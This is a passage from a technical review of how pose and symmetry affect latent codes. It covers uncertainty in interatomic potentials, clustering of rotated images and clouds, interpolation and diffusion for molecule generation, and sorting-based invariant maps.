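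Within each cluster, GRACE measures the Mahalanobis distance from a code z to the cluster's mean μ, √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), where Σ is the cluster's covariance matrix. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the training codes vary widely. If μ and Σ describe a whole dataset with uniform poses and the group acts by orthogonal matrices, the distance is invariant even for raw equivariant codes, because no transformation in the group changes μ or Σ. Smaller clusters may form around particular poses, and the distance may then not be invariant, so GRACE's use of invariant features still matters.

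Lysogorskiy and colleagues also found that invariance is not enough. They compared three sets of invariant features by how well the resulting distances ranked force errors on unfamiliar data:

- **The final hidden layer** had a rank correlation of 0.468. Its features depend on at most 17 numbers, while the positions of seven neighbouring atoms have 18 degrees of freedom after removing rotations. Different arrangements can therefore have the same code.
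- **The projected features without normalisation** had a correlation of 0.600, but failed to flag stretched crystals. As neighbouring atoms move out of range, these features shrink towards zero, which lies inside the training distribution.
- **The normalised features with the added size information** had a correlation of 0.539 and flagged both stretched and compressed crystals. Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose this set.

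All three did worse than an ensemble of three models, which had a correlation of 0.846 but needed three evaluations per prediction. The built-in measure increased the computation needed for a simulation by between less than 1% and about 6%.

The share of atoms flagged also depended on the training data. A GRACE model trained only on the OMat24 dataset flagged 28.9% of atoms in another dataset, SMAX. Its average force error was 8.4 eV/Å on the flagged atoms and 0.123 eV/Å on the rest. A model trained on both datasets flagged only 3.0%.

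Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, obtained weaker results with MACE potentials. They summed each structure's invariant features over its atoms and measured the average distance to the nearest training structures. On familiar materials, this distance had a rank correlation with error of 0.259 for one potential, compared with 0.629 for a small network trained to predict the uncertainty and 0.637 for an ensemble of output layers. The distance also did little better than chance at detecting failed relaxations. Schmid and colleagues suggest that a molecule that has moved to the wrong place on a surface can still have the same nearest neighbours. Summing over atoms may also have weakened the results, given how much pooling mattered for EquiformerV2.

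Potentials also differ in how they arrange their codes. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) tried to reconstruct the codes of four potentials from one another and found large differences. Training constrains the codes only weakly, because many codes can lead to the same energy. Distance in a latent space is therefore not a general measure of chemical similarity, even if the code is invariant. This may be one reason GemNet-OC's distances worked better than EquiformerV2's own.

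Other potentials estimate uncertainty without measuring distances to individual training examples. According to Lysogorskiy and colleagues, Orb-v3 has an extra output that sorts the expected force error on each atom into one of 50 bins, and PET-MAD calculates uncertainty from its last-layer features. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models* (2025) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by retraining only the output layers. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) instead combines existing potentials.

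Full ensembles remain a strong baseline for detecting unfamiliar structures. In *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) trained potentials on liquid boron nitride and tested whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish the liquid from the unfamiliar solid. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an ensemble of ten models scored 1.00 and a method based on last-layer features scored 0.71.

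Pose can affect an uncertainty estimate even when no distances are calculated. A predicted force may be more uncertain in some directions than in others. If R rotates the molecule, the covariance matrix Σ of the force error should become RΣRᵀ. An estimate that gives only a variance along each of three fixed axes cannot satisfy this rule, because a rotation generally introduces covariances between the axes.

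Wang and colleagues designed a potential whose covariance matrix rotates correctly, then tested it on randomly rotated carbon nanotubes. With the potential trained on the full dataset, rotating the test structures changed the rank correlation between its uncertainty and its error by 0.006 on average. The change was 0.043 for a version without the symmetry constraint and 0.077 for an earlier method with separate variances along fixed axes.

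## Clustering

Clustering algorithms group codes without using labels, often to find types of object that nobody has defined in advance. The most common algorithms use ordinary distances between codes instead of quotient distances, so the groups they find in equivariant codes can reflect pose.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its codes, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The procedure is designed to minimise the total squared distance from the codes to their centres. Hierarchical agglomerative clustering starts with every code in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's method, a common rule, chooses the merge that least increases the same total squared distance.

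### Grouping by atom order

In the earlier example, carbon monoxide has the codes (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a second molecule has the codes (1.5, 3) and (3, 1.5). There are two natural ways to divide these four codes into two clusters:

| Grouping | Clusters | Centres | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By molecule | (1, 3) and (3, 1); (1.5, 3) and (3, 1.5) | (2, 2); (2.25, 2.25) | 6.25 |
| By atom order | (1, 3) and (1.5, 3); (3, 1) and (3, 1.5) | (1.25, 3); (3, 1.25) | 0.25 |

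Grouping by atom order splits each molecule between two clusters and puts different molecules together, yet its within-cluster sum of squares is 25 times lower than that of grouping by molecule. Ward's method produces the grouping by atom order because it first merges the codes that are only 0.5 apart. K-means can produce either grouping, depending on its starting centres, but analysts usually run it from several starts and keep the result with the lowest sum of squares, which favours grouping by atom order.

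### How a cluster centre drifts

When the clusters follow the molecules, both centres lie on the line of equal entries, which is the fixed subspace. The same thing happens with rotations, but gradually. Take the ring of radius 1 from the earlier example of concentric rings. If a cluster covers an arc of angle a (in radians), its centre lies at a distance of sin(a/2)/(a/2) from the origin:

| Arc covered by the cluster | Distance of its centre from the origin |
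|---|---|
| 45° | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.90 |
| 180° | 0.64 |
| 360° | 0 |

As a cluster includes more poses, its centre moves towards the origin, the only fixed point. If a cluster contains every pose, its centre is far from all its members, so it has a high clustering loss.

For the two concentric rings described earlier, with radii 1 and 2, giving each class its own cluster puts both centres at the origin, and the average squared distance to the centre is 2.5. Cutting both rings in half with any straight line through the origin reduces this to 1.59, but each cluster then contains half of each class.

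Invariant coordinates can prevent this if the classes differ enough in them. Suppose both classes lie on rings of radius 1 and their codes differ by s in one invariant coordinate. With two clusters, separating the classes leaves less variance within clusters than cutting the rings in half only if s exceeds 4/π, or about 1.27. Even then, an analyst who asks for four clusters may get two halves of each class and mistake them for subtypes.

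Decoding a cluster centre can also give a misleading picture of a typical member. If the decoder is equivariant, a centre that no rotation changes must decode to an output that no rotation changes. For a digit, that output is a circular pattern instead of a recognisable numeral.

Similar effects occur in ordinary networks. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, trained a variational autoencoder with two latent dimensions on randomly rotated digits. The codes for 0, 1, 3 and 8 formed nested rings, with radii from 0.40 for the zeros to 2.24 for the ones. The centres of the rings decoded to averages over all rotations. In models trained on a single digit (0, 1 or 8), images 90° apart had codes 2.7 to 2.8 apart on average, but images 180° apart had codes 0.17 to 0.67 apart, because these digits look similar upside down.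 A clustering algorithm would therefore tend to group an image with its upside-down copy before its sideways one.

### Centres in the quotient space

An algorithm can avoid the drift by aligning objects before it averages them. *Wasserstein K-Means for Clustering Tomographic Projections* (2020) describes a version of k-means for electron microscope images of molecules. For each image, the algorithm searches over every centre and a set of rotation angles for the closest match. It then undoes the rotation and averages the aligned images to update the centre.

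This procedure, which alternates between alignment and averaging, can get stuck at a centre that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The best centre is the point with the smallest average squared quotient distance to a set of codes. In *Certifiably Correct Fréchet Means in Orbit Spaces*, Mixon, Needham and Willey (2026) prove that finding this point is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently. This is true even for a group with only two members, one that leaves a vector alone and one that reverses its sign.

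The problem is easy if the codes are already aligned, meaning that the ordinary distance between any two equals their quotient distance. Mixon and colleagues show that the ordinary mean is then the correct centre. For reorderings, codes are aligned if their entries rise and fall in the same order.

Moving every object into a standard range of poses does not always align the data. *Averaging Orientations with Molecular Symmetry in Cryo-EM* (2023) clusters viewing directions, rather than latent codes, for a molecule with threefold rotational symmetry. The conventional method rotates every direction into one third of the sphere and then runs ordinary k-means. The rotation can place two nearly equivalent directions at opposite edges of that region, where their ordinary distance is large. In four runs, the conventional method assigned between 60.0% and 75.6% of directions to the correct cluster,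 while k-means with the quotient distance assigned all of them correctly.

### Rotated and shifted digits

In an early experiment, Nasiri and Bepler (2022, *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE*) compared clustering with and without a separate representation of pose. They rotated MNIST digits by angles drawn uniformly from the full circle and shifted them at random, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, within 50 × 50 pixel images. They then trained several variational autoencoders (VAEs), applied hierarchical clustering to the codes of 10,000 test images, and matched the clusters to digits to maximize accuracy. Guessing among the ten classes would give an accuracy of about 10%.

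| Model | Encoder | Dimensions of the clustered code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | Ordinary | 4 | 12.8% |
| Beta-VAE | Ordinary | 4 | 18.0% |
| Spatial-VAE | Ordinary | 2 | 28.2% |
| TARGET-VAE | Equivariant | 2 | 63.4% |
| TARGET-VAE | Equivariant | 32 | 71.2% |

The standard VAE and beta-VAE, a variant with a stronger penalty on the code distribution, store content and pose in the same latent coordinates. Spatial-VAE, an earlier model by Bepler and colleagues, has separate outputs for content, rotation and position. It rotates and shifts the pixel coordinates to match the predicted pose, then passes them to the decoder with the content code. The content code therefore does not need to include the pose if the encoder predicts it well. On these digits, however, spatial-VAE's predicted angles had a correlation of only 0.005 with the true ones.

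TARGET-VAE combines the same kind of decoder with an equivariant encoder, which applies its filters at every position and at 4, 8 or 16 rotations. The encoder assigns a probability to each combination of position and rotation, and predicts a content code and a more precise angle for each. With 16 rotations, the setting used in the table, the correlation between predicted and true angles was 0.93.

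Equivariant layers alone did not produce this improvement. In a version with four rotations, Nasiri and Bepler kept the equivariant layers but merged their rotation channels, so the model no longer chose among rotations. Clustering accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary layers and 56.6% for the full four-rotation model. Clustering improved substantially only when the model also predicted the pose accurately.

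The accuracies of 12.8% and 71.2% are not directly comparable, because the codes have 4 and 32 dimensions. Spatial-VAE and the smaller TARGET-VAE are easier to compare, because they have the same content code size and number of parameters. Rotation cannot explain all of the standard VAE's failure, since its accuracy was still only 15.3% on a second dataset with the same shifts but rotations concentrated around upright (a standard deviation of 45°). The table includes no results for clustering on raw equivariant codes, since TARGET-VAE's content code leaves out the pose by design.

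TARGET-VAE's best accuracy on the second dataset was 77.7%, and its most common error was to confuse 6 and 9. A rotated 6 can look like a 9, so a content code that ignores rotation may lose information that the labels depend on.

### Cloud types that follow orientation

Clusters created by pose are harder to recognise when no correct labels exist. In *Data-driven Cloud Clustering via a Rotationally Invariant Autoencoder*, Kurihana, Moyer and colleagues (2021) looked for types of cloud in satellite images, where the same type can appear in any orientation. All their encoders were ordinary convolutional networks. Of the 12 clusters produced with a conventional autoencoder, two were of thick, high ice clouds, which tended to tilt clockwise in one cluster and anticlockwise in the other.

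This autoencoder passed the study's tests of whether clusters differed physically, captured spatial patterns and were well separated, and failed only the two tests of rotation. Clusters can therefore look scientifically reasonable even if some of the boundaries between them reflect differences in pose.

Kurihana and colleagues trained another autoencoder using two loss terms to remove the effect of rotation. The first penalizes differences between an image's reconstruction and those of its rotated copies. The second compares each reconstruction with whichever rotation of the input matches it best, so the decoder can reconstruct every cloud in a standard orientation.

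A test of the result compared the cluster labels of 2,000 new images with those of 11 copies of each, rotated in steps of 30°. Agreement was scored by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. As the number of clusters increased to 2,000, the rotation-invariant autoencoder's score levelled off at 0.9. A competing "rotation-aware" autoencoder, which also had a rotation term in its loss, scored 0.88 with 128 clusters but fell to 0.64 with more. The conventional autoencoder's score also fell as the number of clusters grew.

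The rival model's decline may have had little to do with pose. The model's reconstructions were poor, and Kurihana and colleagues concluded that its codes contained too little spatial detail to distinguish similar clouds, so its cluster assignments became close to random. Low agreement between rotated copies can thus result from lost information as well as from sensitivity to rotation. The comparison with the conventional autoencoder was also not fully controlled, because that model had a different architecture and about 18 times as many training images.

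Kurihana, Moyer and Foster (2022) later used the rotation-invariant method to build *AICCA*, a public atlas of clouds over the ocean. They sorted 198 million image patches from 22 years of satellite data into 42 classes. To do this, they clustered the codes of about 75,000 patches, then assigned every patch in the atlas to the class with the nearest centre by Euclidean distance. Any effect of pose on those centres would therefore have influenced classification throughout the atlas.

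Removing pose did not make the classes unique. When Kurihana and colleagues clustered different subsets of the data, the average agreement was 0.48 with eight clusters and 0.32 with 48 clusters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Insight into cloud processes from unsupervised classification with a rotation-invariant autoencoder* (Kurihana, Foster et al., 2022) used the atlas to study the loss of low cloud off Southern California. Between 2003 and 2021, four common classes of stratocumulus became rarer, by up to two thirds in some places, while several classes of sparser cloud became more common. If the classes had depended on the clouds' orientation, a change in orientation could have looked like a change in cloud type.

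### Shapes, tissue and wafers

A separate output for pose does not guarantee that the rest of the code is free of pose information. *Geometric Disentanglement for Generative Latent Shape Models* (Aumentado-Armstrong, Tsogkas and colleagues, 2019) describes an autoencoder trained on three-dimensional shapes, with an ordinary encoder that has one output for rotation and another for shape. The researchers rotated ten shapes to 40 angles each about the vertical axis and plotted only the shape codes with t-SNE. The codes for the copies of a shape fell into a few groups instead of being identical. When the researchers set the rotation output to the same value for every copy, the decoded shapes still had two or three different orientations. Penalizing differences between the shape codes of rotated copies did not fully solve the problem and seemed to make reconstruction worse.

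*Leveraging Convolutional and Graph Networks for an Unsupervised Remote Sensing Labelling Tool* (2025) describes clusters from an earlier satellite-image tool that lacked rotation invariance. The clusters followed the orientation of the boundary between land and sea, and they included some images of cloud and water because the edges in those images ran in the same direction.

*Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology* (2025) tests ordinary and equivariant encoders on rotated tissue images. In t-SNE plots, rotation moved an ordinary network's codes so far that labelled clusters mixed. The clusters also shifted for E2CNN, an equivariant baseline. E2CNN's segmentation of tissue regions stayed the same at certain rotation angles but changed substantially in between, as expected if the network is exactly equivariant only at a finite set of angles. The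 codes of SRENet, the equivariant network the paper proposes, were much more stable.

*DECOR* (Stanley Jothiraj, Karunanidhi and Eichmeyer, 2025), a study of defects on semiconductor wafers, found a smaller benefit from equivariance. It compared an ordinary autoencoder with one whose encoder is equivariant to quarter turns and reflections and then pools over these transformations. It scored the clusters by normalised mutual information with the defect labels, where 1 is a perfect match. With k-means, the score rose from 0.503 for the ordinary encoder to 0.529 for the equivariant one. With DeepDPM, which infers the number of clusters, it rose from 0.498 to 0.543.

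These gains may understate the benefit of a fully invariant code. As described, the pooling step combines the orientation channels but leaves each feature at its position on the wafer, so the next linear layer could make the code depend on orientation again. Stanley Jothiraj and colleagues show clusters that contain similar defects at different angles, but they do not report whether rotated copies of the same wafer fall in the same cluster.

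## Interpolation and molecule generation

To interpolate between two molecules with latent codes z₁ and z₂, an analyst decodes points of the form

αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, for values of α from 0 to 1

If the molecules decoded along a line between two latent codes change gradually, the model has probably placed similar molecules near one another. Chemists can also use interpolation to look for molecules that combine the properties of two known ones. With raw equivariant codes, every point on the line, including its ends, depends on the poses of the two molecules.

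### Lines between unaligned codes

Suppose a permutation-equivariant autoencoder gives a three-atom molecule the code (1, 2, 6) in one atom order and (6, 1, 2) in another. Interpolating between these codes should show no change, since both represent the same molecule. But the midpoint is (3.5, 1.5, 4), which is not a reordering of (1, 2, 6). Its quotient distance from the molecule's code is 2.55. Only the endpoints of the interpolation line lie in the molecule's orbit.

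This happens whenever the group preserves lengths. The codes z and gz then have the same length, so if they differ, their midpoint is shorter than either. Both codes have the same component in the fixed subspace, so only the pose-dependent part shrinks.

Atoms can also change rank along the line. In this example, the first atom's entry starts lowest and ends highest, so it must equal the second atom's entry at one point, (1.83, 1.83, 5.33), and the third's at another, (3.78, 1.44, 3.78). At such points, an equivariant decoder cannot treat the two atoms with equal entries differently.

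### The symmetric midpoint

Carbon monoxide gives the simplest proof. Its codes are (1, 3) and (3, 1), so their midpoint is m = (2, 2). Let s be the swap of the two atoms and k an equivariant decoder. Since sm = m,

k(m) = k(sm) = s k(m)

Swapping the atoms therefore leaves the decoder's output unchanged, so the decoder must give both atoms the same probabilities for carbon and oxygen. A decoder that picks the most likely type for each atom can produce two carbons or two oxygens, but never carbon monoxide. If it gives each atom an even chance of being carbon or oxygen and draws the two types independently, it produces one of each only half the time. More training cannot fix this, because it follows from equivariance alone.

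In a larger molecule, two atoms with equal entries must likewise receive the same type and the same bonds to every other atom. In a section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt state the general rule that an equivariant model's output has at least as much symmetry as its input. *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related problem for a ring of four identical nodes. The encoder gives all four the same code, so the decoder cannot recover which pairs are connected. Adding random noise to the nodes before encoding gives them different codes.

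If a pair of coordinates z rotates with an image, a half turn changes z to −z, and the midpoint between the two is zero. If the code consists only of such pairs, an equivariant decoder must turn this midpoint into a circular pattern, as it does with a cluster centre at the origin. For a smaller angle θ, the midpoint's length is cos(θ/2) times the original, or 0.71 times for a quarter turn. If a pair rotates by twice the image's angle, its midpoint is already zero at a quarter turn. Because these two kinds of pair shrink by different amounts, the midpoint of a code that contains both can combine features in proportions that neither end has.

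*Breaking the Symmetry* (2022) gives a similar proof for reflections. If an object is its own mirror image, an equivariant network's output cannot have a component perpendicular to the mirror plane.

### Interpolating between QM9 molecules

Hansen and colleagues used their molecular autoencoder to interpolate between molecules in two ways, along a line joining their raw codes and along a line joining their sorted codes. Both lines had the same molecules at their ends, apart from the order of the atoms. For one pair of molecules, the team decoded 25 points along each line. The decoded structure varied greatly along the raw line but changed much more smoothly along the sorted one.

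The Hamming distance between two decoded graphs is the number of entries in which they differ. Over 10,000 interpolations, the average distance between consecutive molecules tended to be larger for raw codes. Atom order affects Hamming distance but probably doesn't explain the result. Each atom's entry changes gradually along a straight line, so the atoms don't suddenly change places in the list.

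Sorted codes are safer to interpolate because they form a convex set, meaning that the line between any two members stays inside the set. If x₁ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y₂, then

αx₁ + (1 − α)y₁ ≤ αx₂ + (1 − α)y₂

Every point on the line is therefore already sorted, and no atoms change rank. Two orderings of the same molecule have the same sorted code, so the line between them is a single point. For different molecules, the line's length equals their quotient distance, because sorting preserves that distance.

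The random invariant map that separated the digits in two-dimensional plots cannot be used for interpolation. It generally has no inverse, so an analyst cannot turn a point between two of its outputs back into a latent code to decode.

### Line length and chemical validity

The line between two raw codes is never shorter than the line between their sorted codes, because the quotient distance never exceeds the ordinary distance. With 25 equally spaced points on each line, the raw line usually has longer steps, so consecutive molecules could differ more even if the decoder were equally smooth everywhere.

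The effect could be large. Suppose the nine entries of each code were independent standard normal values, which is the distribution that the autoencoder's training loss favours. Two random codes would then give the following typical values (root mean square for the first three rows, average for the last):

| Quantity | Raw codes | Sorted codes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the line | 4.24 | 2.02 |
| Length of each of 24 steps | 0.18 | 0.08 |
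| Distance of the midpoint from the origin | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| Pairs of atoms that change rank | 18 | 0 |

Under this assumption, step length alone could roughly double the change between consecutive molecules. Hansen and colleagues do not control for step length, which they could have done by placing points the same distance apart on both lines. The raw line would then have about twice as many points.

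The extra length is still a disadvantage, since the raw line takes a longer route between the same two molecules. The experiment doesn't show whether molecules also change faster per unit of distance along the raw line, but the last two rows of the table give some reason to expect this. A typical code would be 3 units from the origin, so raw midpoints tend to fall where the decoder had fewer training examples, and many pairs of atoms become indistinguishable along the way.

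The experiment also does not measure chemical validity, such as whether each atom has a possible number of bonds. A line that decoded to the same impossible molecule at all 25 points would have a Hamming distance of zero. Smoothness is therefore weak evidence that sorted interpolation would help a chemist find usable molecules.

### Labelled and invariant codes

Another way to remove the ambiguity of atom order is to label the parts of the code. *Manipulating 3D Molecules in a Fixed-Dimensional SE(3)-Equivariant Latent Space* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced MolFLAE, an autoencoder that represents every molecule with ten virtual atoms. Each virtual atom has its own learned label, so the first virtual atom in one code always corresponds to the first in another. Each also has a position, which rotates with the molecule, and a feature vector, which does not.

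Chen and colleagues interpolated along straight lines and measured how steadily the molecules' properties changed. With eight interpolation points, the correlation between a molecule's place on the line and its relative similarity to the molecules at its two ends was 0.93. The correlation was 0.91 for surface area, but only 0.43 for the share of carbon atoms with four single bonds. They did not report how many intermediate molecules were valid.

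Chen and colleagues describe no step that aligns the two molecules' orientations before interpolation. If the two endpoints are the same molecule, with one copy rotated 180 degrees, the midpoints of all ten virtual atoms fall on a single line, the axis of rotation. The feature vectors stay the same, but the positions also affect the generated molecule's shape. When Chen and colleagues combined one molecule's positions with another's features, the result had a shape similarity of 0.394 to the molecule that supplied the positions and 0.174 to the one that supplied the features.

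Alignment would be easy to add because the virtual atoms already correspond. The Kabsch algorithm, which finds the rotation that best superimposes two matched sets of points, could align them directly, and Chen and colleagues demonstrate this use separately. But alignment is not always desirable, because if two drugs bind to the same protein, it would discard useful information about their orientations in the binding site.

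*GraViti* (Bresson, Divriotis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity of atom order by using an invariant encoder. The decoder makes one copy of the molecule's single code for each atom and adds a different positional signal to each copy. Without these signals, the copies would be identical and the decoder would have to treat every atom alike, as happens at the midpoint for carbon monoxide.

GraViti's training loss compares atoms in the order given by the dataset, without searching for the best match. This works well if the order is consistent. GraViti perfectly reconstructed 98.4% of molecules with up to 32 heavy atoms, compared with 73.3% for GRALE, an earlier model that matches atoms during training. On a dataset of graphs with no natural order, GraViti's accuracy was close to zero. Imposing a generic order raised it to 80.5%, still well below that of models that use matching.

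### Alignment before training

Many molecule generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. During training, the network receives a molecule with added noise and predicts the original. To minimise squared error, it must predict the average of all originals that could have produced the noisy input, including copies of one molecule in different orientations.

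*Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-atom molecule whose bond has a fixed length. Averaging over orientations shortens the bond, just as the midpoint of z and gz is shorter than either code. The standard sampling procedure needs this average, and the orientation becomes clearer as the noise decreases, so the average is not an error here. However, the network has to learn about orientation as well as shape.

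*Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the unavoidable training error into two parts, one from the difficulty of generating molecules in a standard pose and one from uncertainty about the pose. Putting every molecule in a standard pose before training removes the second part. This helps only networks without the corresponding built-in symmetry, because an equivariant network has the same error in every pose. After generating a molecule, the method applies a random transformation so that all poses are equally likely again.

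In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues standardised only the order of the atoms and gave the network each atom's rank. On GEOM-DRUG, a dataset of drug-like molecules, this raised the share of valid molecules from 93.9% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sampling time.

Ding and Hofmann (2025), in *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment*, instead train a small network to choose a rotation for each molecule. They train it jointly with an autoencoder that encodes and reconstructs the rotated molecule. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the small network learns to choose orientations that are easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct. An ordinary diffusion model then learns to generate the autoencoder's codes for the rotated molecules.

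The decoder must not be equivariant. If both the encoder E and the decoder D were, then for any rotation R,

‖D(E(Rx)) − Rx‖ = ‖R D(E(x)) − Rx‖ = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖

The error would be the same for every rotation, so the rotation network would have nothing to learn from.

Ding and Hofmann tested the method on QM9 with the same type of non-equivariant diffusion network in each case. A molecule counts as stable if all its atoms have the correct number of bonds:

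| Treatment of orientation | Stable molecules | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Random rotations during training | 78.7% | 90.5% |
| Alignment to each molecule's principal axes | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| Learned alignment | 85.8% | 93.8% |

The first two rows come from earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The best equivariant model in the comparison, GeoLDM, produced 89.4% stable and 93.8% valid molecules. With a larger transformer, learned alignment produced 87.3% stable and 94.1% valid molecules. It generated 100 molecules in 19 seconds, while GeoLDM took 49 seconds.

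A model can generate good molecules and still give the same molecule more than one code. Ding and Hofmann do not require rotated copies of a molecule to end up in exactly the same pose, so an analyst may still need to align the copies' codes. Dropping equivariance does not remove this ambiguity, since VoxMol, a generator without built-in rotational symmetry, gives rotated copies different embeddings, according to *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025).

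### Diffusion on the quotient space

Xu and colleagues leave the molecules unaligned and change how the diffusion model moves them. For points in a plane under rotation, each orbit is a circle. A small step can move a point along its orbit, which changes only its pose, or towards another orbit, which changes the object. Their method keeps only the movement towards other orbits.

For a molecule, movement along an orbit is a rotation of the whole molecule, and movement between orbits changes its shape. Let xₙ be the position of atom n relative to the molecule's centre, and vₙ its proposed movement. After removing any shift of the whole molecule, the method replaces vₙ with

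vₙ − (K⁻¹L) × xₙ, where L = Σ xₙ × vₙ

Here × is the vector cross product, L is the total angular momentum if all atoms have equal mass, and K is the matrix describing how the atoms are spread around the centre. The subtracted term is the rigid rotation that accounts for L. The training loss excludes the same component, so the network does not have to predict how the molecule should rotate.

If sampling includes random noise, removing rotation requires a correction. In the plane, a small sideways step follows the tangent to a circle around the origin, so it ends slightly further from the origin. Random sideways steps therefore cause a slow outward drift. Removing them also removes the drift, so without a correction the model would generate the wrong distribution of distances from the origin. The correction adds back the drift but not the sideways steps.

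Earlier generators tried to simplify training by rotating the target molecule. GeoDiff aligns the target with the noisy input, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, aligns it with the network's own output. In the two-atom example, the network then learns the full bond length, but the standard sampler needs the shorter average. Xu and colleagues show that this mismatch can distort the distribution of generated molecules.

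Xu and colleagues tested the methods on drug-like molecules by measuring the share of known three-dimensional structures that had a close match among the generated ones. This share was 74.9% for their reproduction of an existing model, 75.1% with GeoDiff's alignment, 71.7% with AlphaFold 3's and 78.5% with quotient-space diffusion. The existing model's developers had reported 78.2%, and Xu and colleagues attribute their own lower figure to changes in data processing. Quotient-space diffusion therefore improved on the published result by only 0.3 percentage points.

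The evidence from proteins is stronger. With deterministic sampling, quotient-space diffusion reduced a 60-million-parameter model's distance from the distribution of known protein structures from 83.2 to 69.9, while AlphaFold 3's alignment increased it to 229.0. A standard model with 200 million parameters scored 85.4, so the smaller model matched the known distribution better. But 19.6% of the larger model's structures were designable, meaning that some amino-acid sequence is predicted to fold into them, compared with 15.6% of the smaller model's.

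## Correcting for reordering: sorting and matching

An analyst can remove the effect of pose after training by passing the codes through an invariant map s and analysing the output instead. If f is the encoder, then

s(f(gx)) = s(g f(x)) = s(f(x))

so each object has one output, whatever its pose. Hansen and colleagues see it as a strength of this approach that it places no restriction on the network or its training. The hard part is finding a map that removes the pose without also removing information about the object.

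### What an invariant map can preserve

An invariant map s defines a function s′ on orbits, with s′([z]) = s(z). Applying s is therefore the same as replacing the code z with its orbit [z] and then applying s′, which may discard more information. For example, the invariant map s(z) = 0 discards everything.

Hansen and colleagues rank invariant maps by how much of the quotient space s′ preserves:

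| Property of s′ | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | A small enough change to an orbit changes the output only slightly | Different orbits can have the same output |
| Quotient map | In addition, a set of outputs is open exactly when the matching set of orbits is open | Different orbits can have the same output |
| Homeomorphism | Different orbits have different outputs, and neighbourhoods match in both directions | Distances can stretch or shrink |
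| Isometry | The distance between outputs equals the quotient distance | Nothing is lost except pose |

The useless map s(z) = 0 is continuous and is a quotient map onto its single output, so the first two properties do not guarantee that a map preserves any information. They are easy to check, however, because s′ has each property exactly when s does. If s is a quotient map and also gives different orbits different outputs, then s′ is a homeomorphism.

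Even a homeomorphism can change which codes are nearest neighbours. Suppose s sorts a code's entries and then cubes them. Raising an entry from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by 0.001, while raising one from 10 to 10.1 moves it by 30.3.

If no homeomorphism is available, Hansen and colleagues suggest that an analyst might accept a map that scrambles neighbourhoods but still gives every orbit its own output. The analyst could use such a map to find duplicate molecules in a database, but it would be a poor basis for clustering.

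### Why sorting is exact

For a network with one latent number per atom, sorting each code in ascending order is an isometry. The sorted list doesn't depend on the order of the atoms, and it determines the orbit because its reorderings are exactly the codes in that orbit.

To see that sorting also preserves distances, take two entries x₁ ≤ x₂ from one code and two entries y₁ ≤ y₂ from another. Pairing them in order gives a squared distance of (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)². Pairing them crosswise gives (x₁ − y₂)² + (x₂ − y₁)², which is larger by

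2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) ≥ 0

For example, pairing (1, 4) with (2, 7) in order gives 10, and pairing them crosswise gives 40.

For longer codes, uncrossing two pairs that cross never raises the total. From any starting pairing, a finite number of these swaps removes every crossing, so the smallest entry of one code is paired with the smallest of the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. No other pairing has a lower total, so the distance between the sorted codes is the quotient distance. This is a form of the rearrangement inequality, by which the sum of products x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ is largest when both lists are in the same order.

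The convex set of sorted codes is also a cone, so multiplying a sorted code by a positive number gives another sorted code. Because the set is convex, any k-means centre of sorted codes is also sorted, but extrapolating from sorted codes can produce an unsorted one. For example, continuing the line from (0, 3) through (1, 2) by another step of the same size gives (2, 1), which is out of order. Moving far along a principal component can produce an unsorted code in the same way.

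Sorting also changes what each coordinate means. The third coordinate of a sorted code is the third-smallest value, which may belong to a carbon atom in one molecule and an oxygen atom in another. To trace a coordinate back to an atom, an analyst must store the reordering that sorted the code.

### What pooling loses

Pooling is the more common way to make a code invariant, but it keeps much less. Each summary in this table is the same for both of the codes beside it:

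| Summary | Codes with the same summary | Quotient distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | (0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2) | 2.45 |
| Maximum | (0, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 3) | 4.24 |
| Sum and maximum together | (0, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3) | 1.41 |

If every code has the same length, as in the padded molecular graphs, the sum is a fixed multiple of the mean, so both give the same nearest neighbours. If the mean is taken over only the real atoms, it also discards how many there are. For example, the codes (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3) both have a mean of 2, but their sums are 4 and 8.

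Adding a few more summaries cannot fully solve the problem. Dym, Wellershoff and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings*, note that a continuous invariant map needs at least as many outputs as the code has numbers to tell all orbits apart. A nine-atom code with one number per atom therefore needs at least nine outputs, and sorting provides exactly nine.

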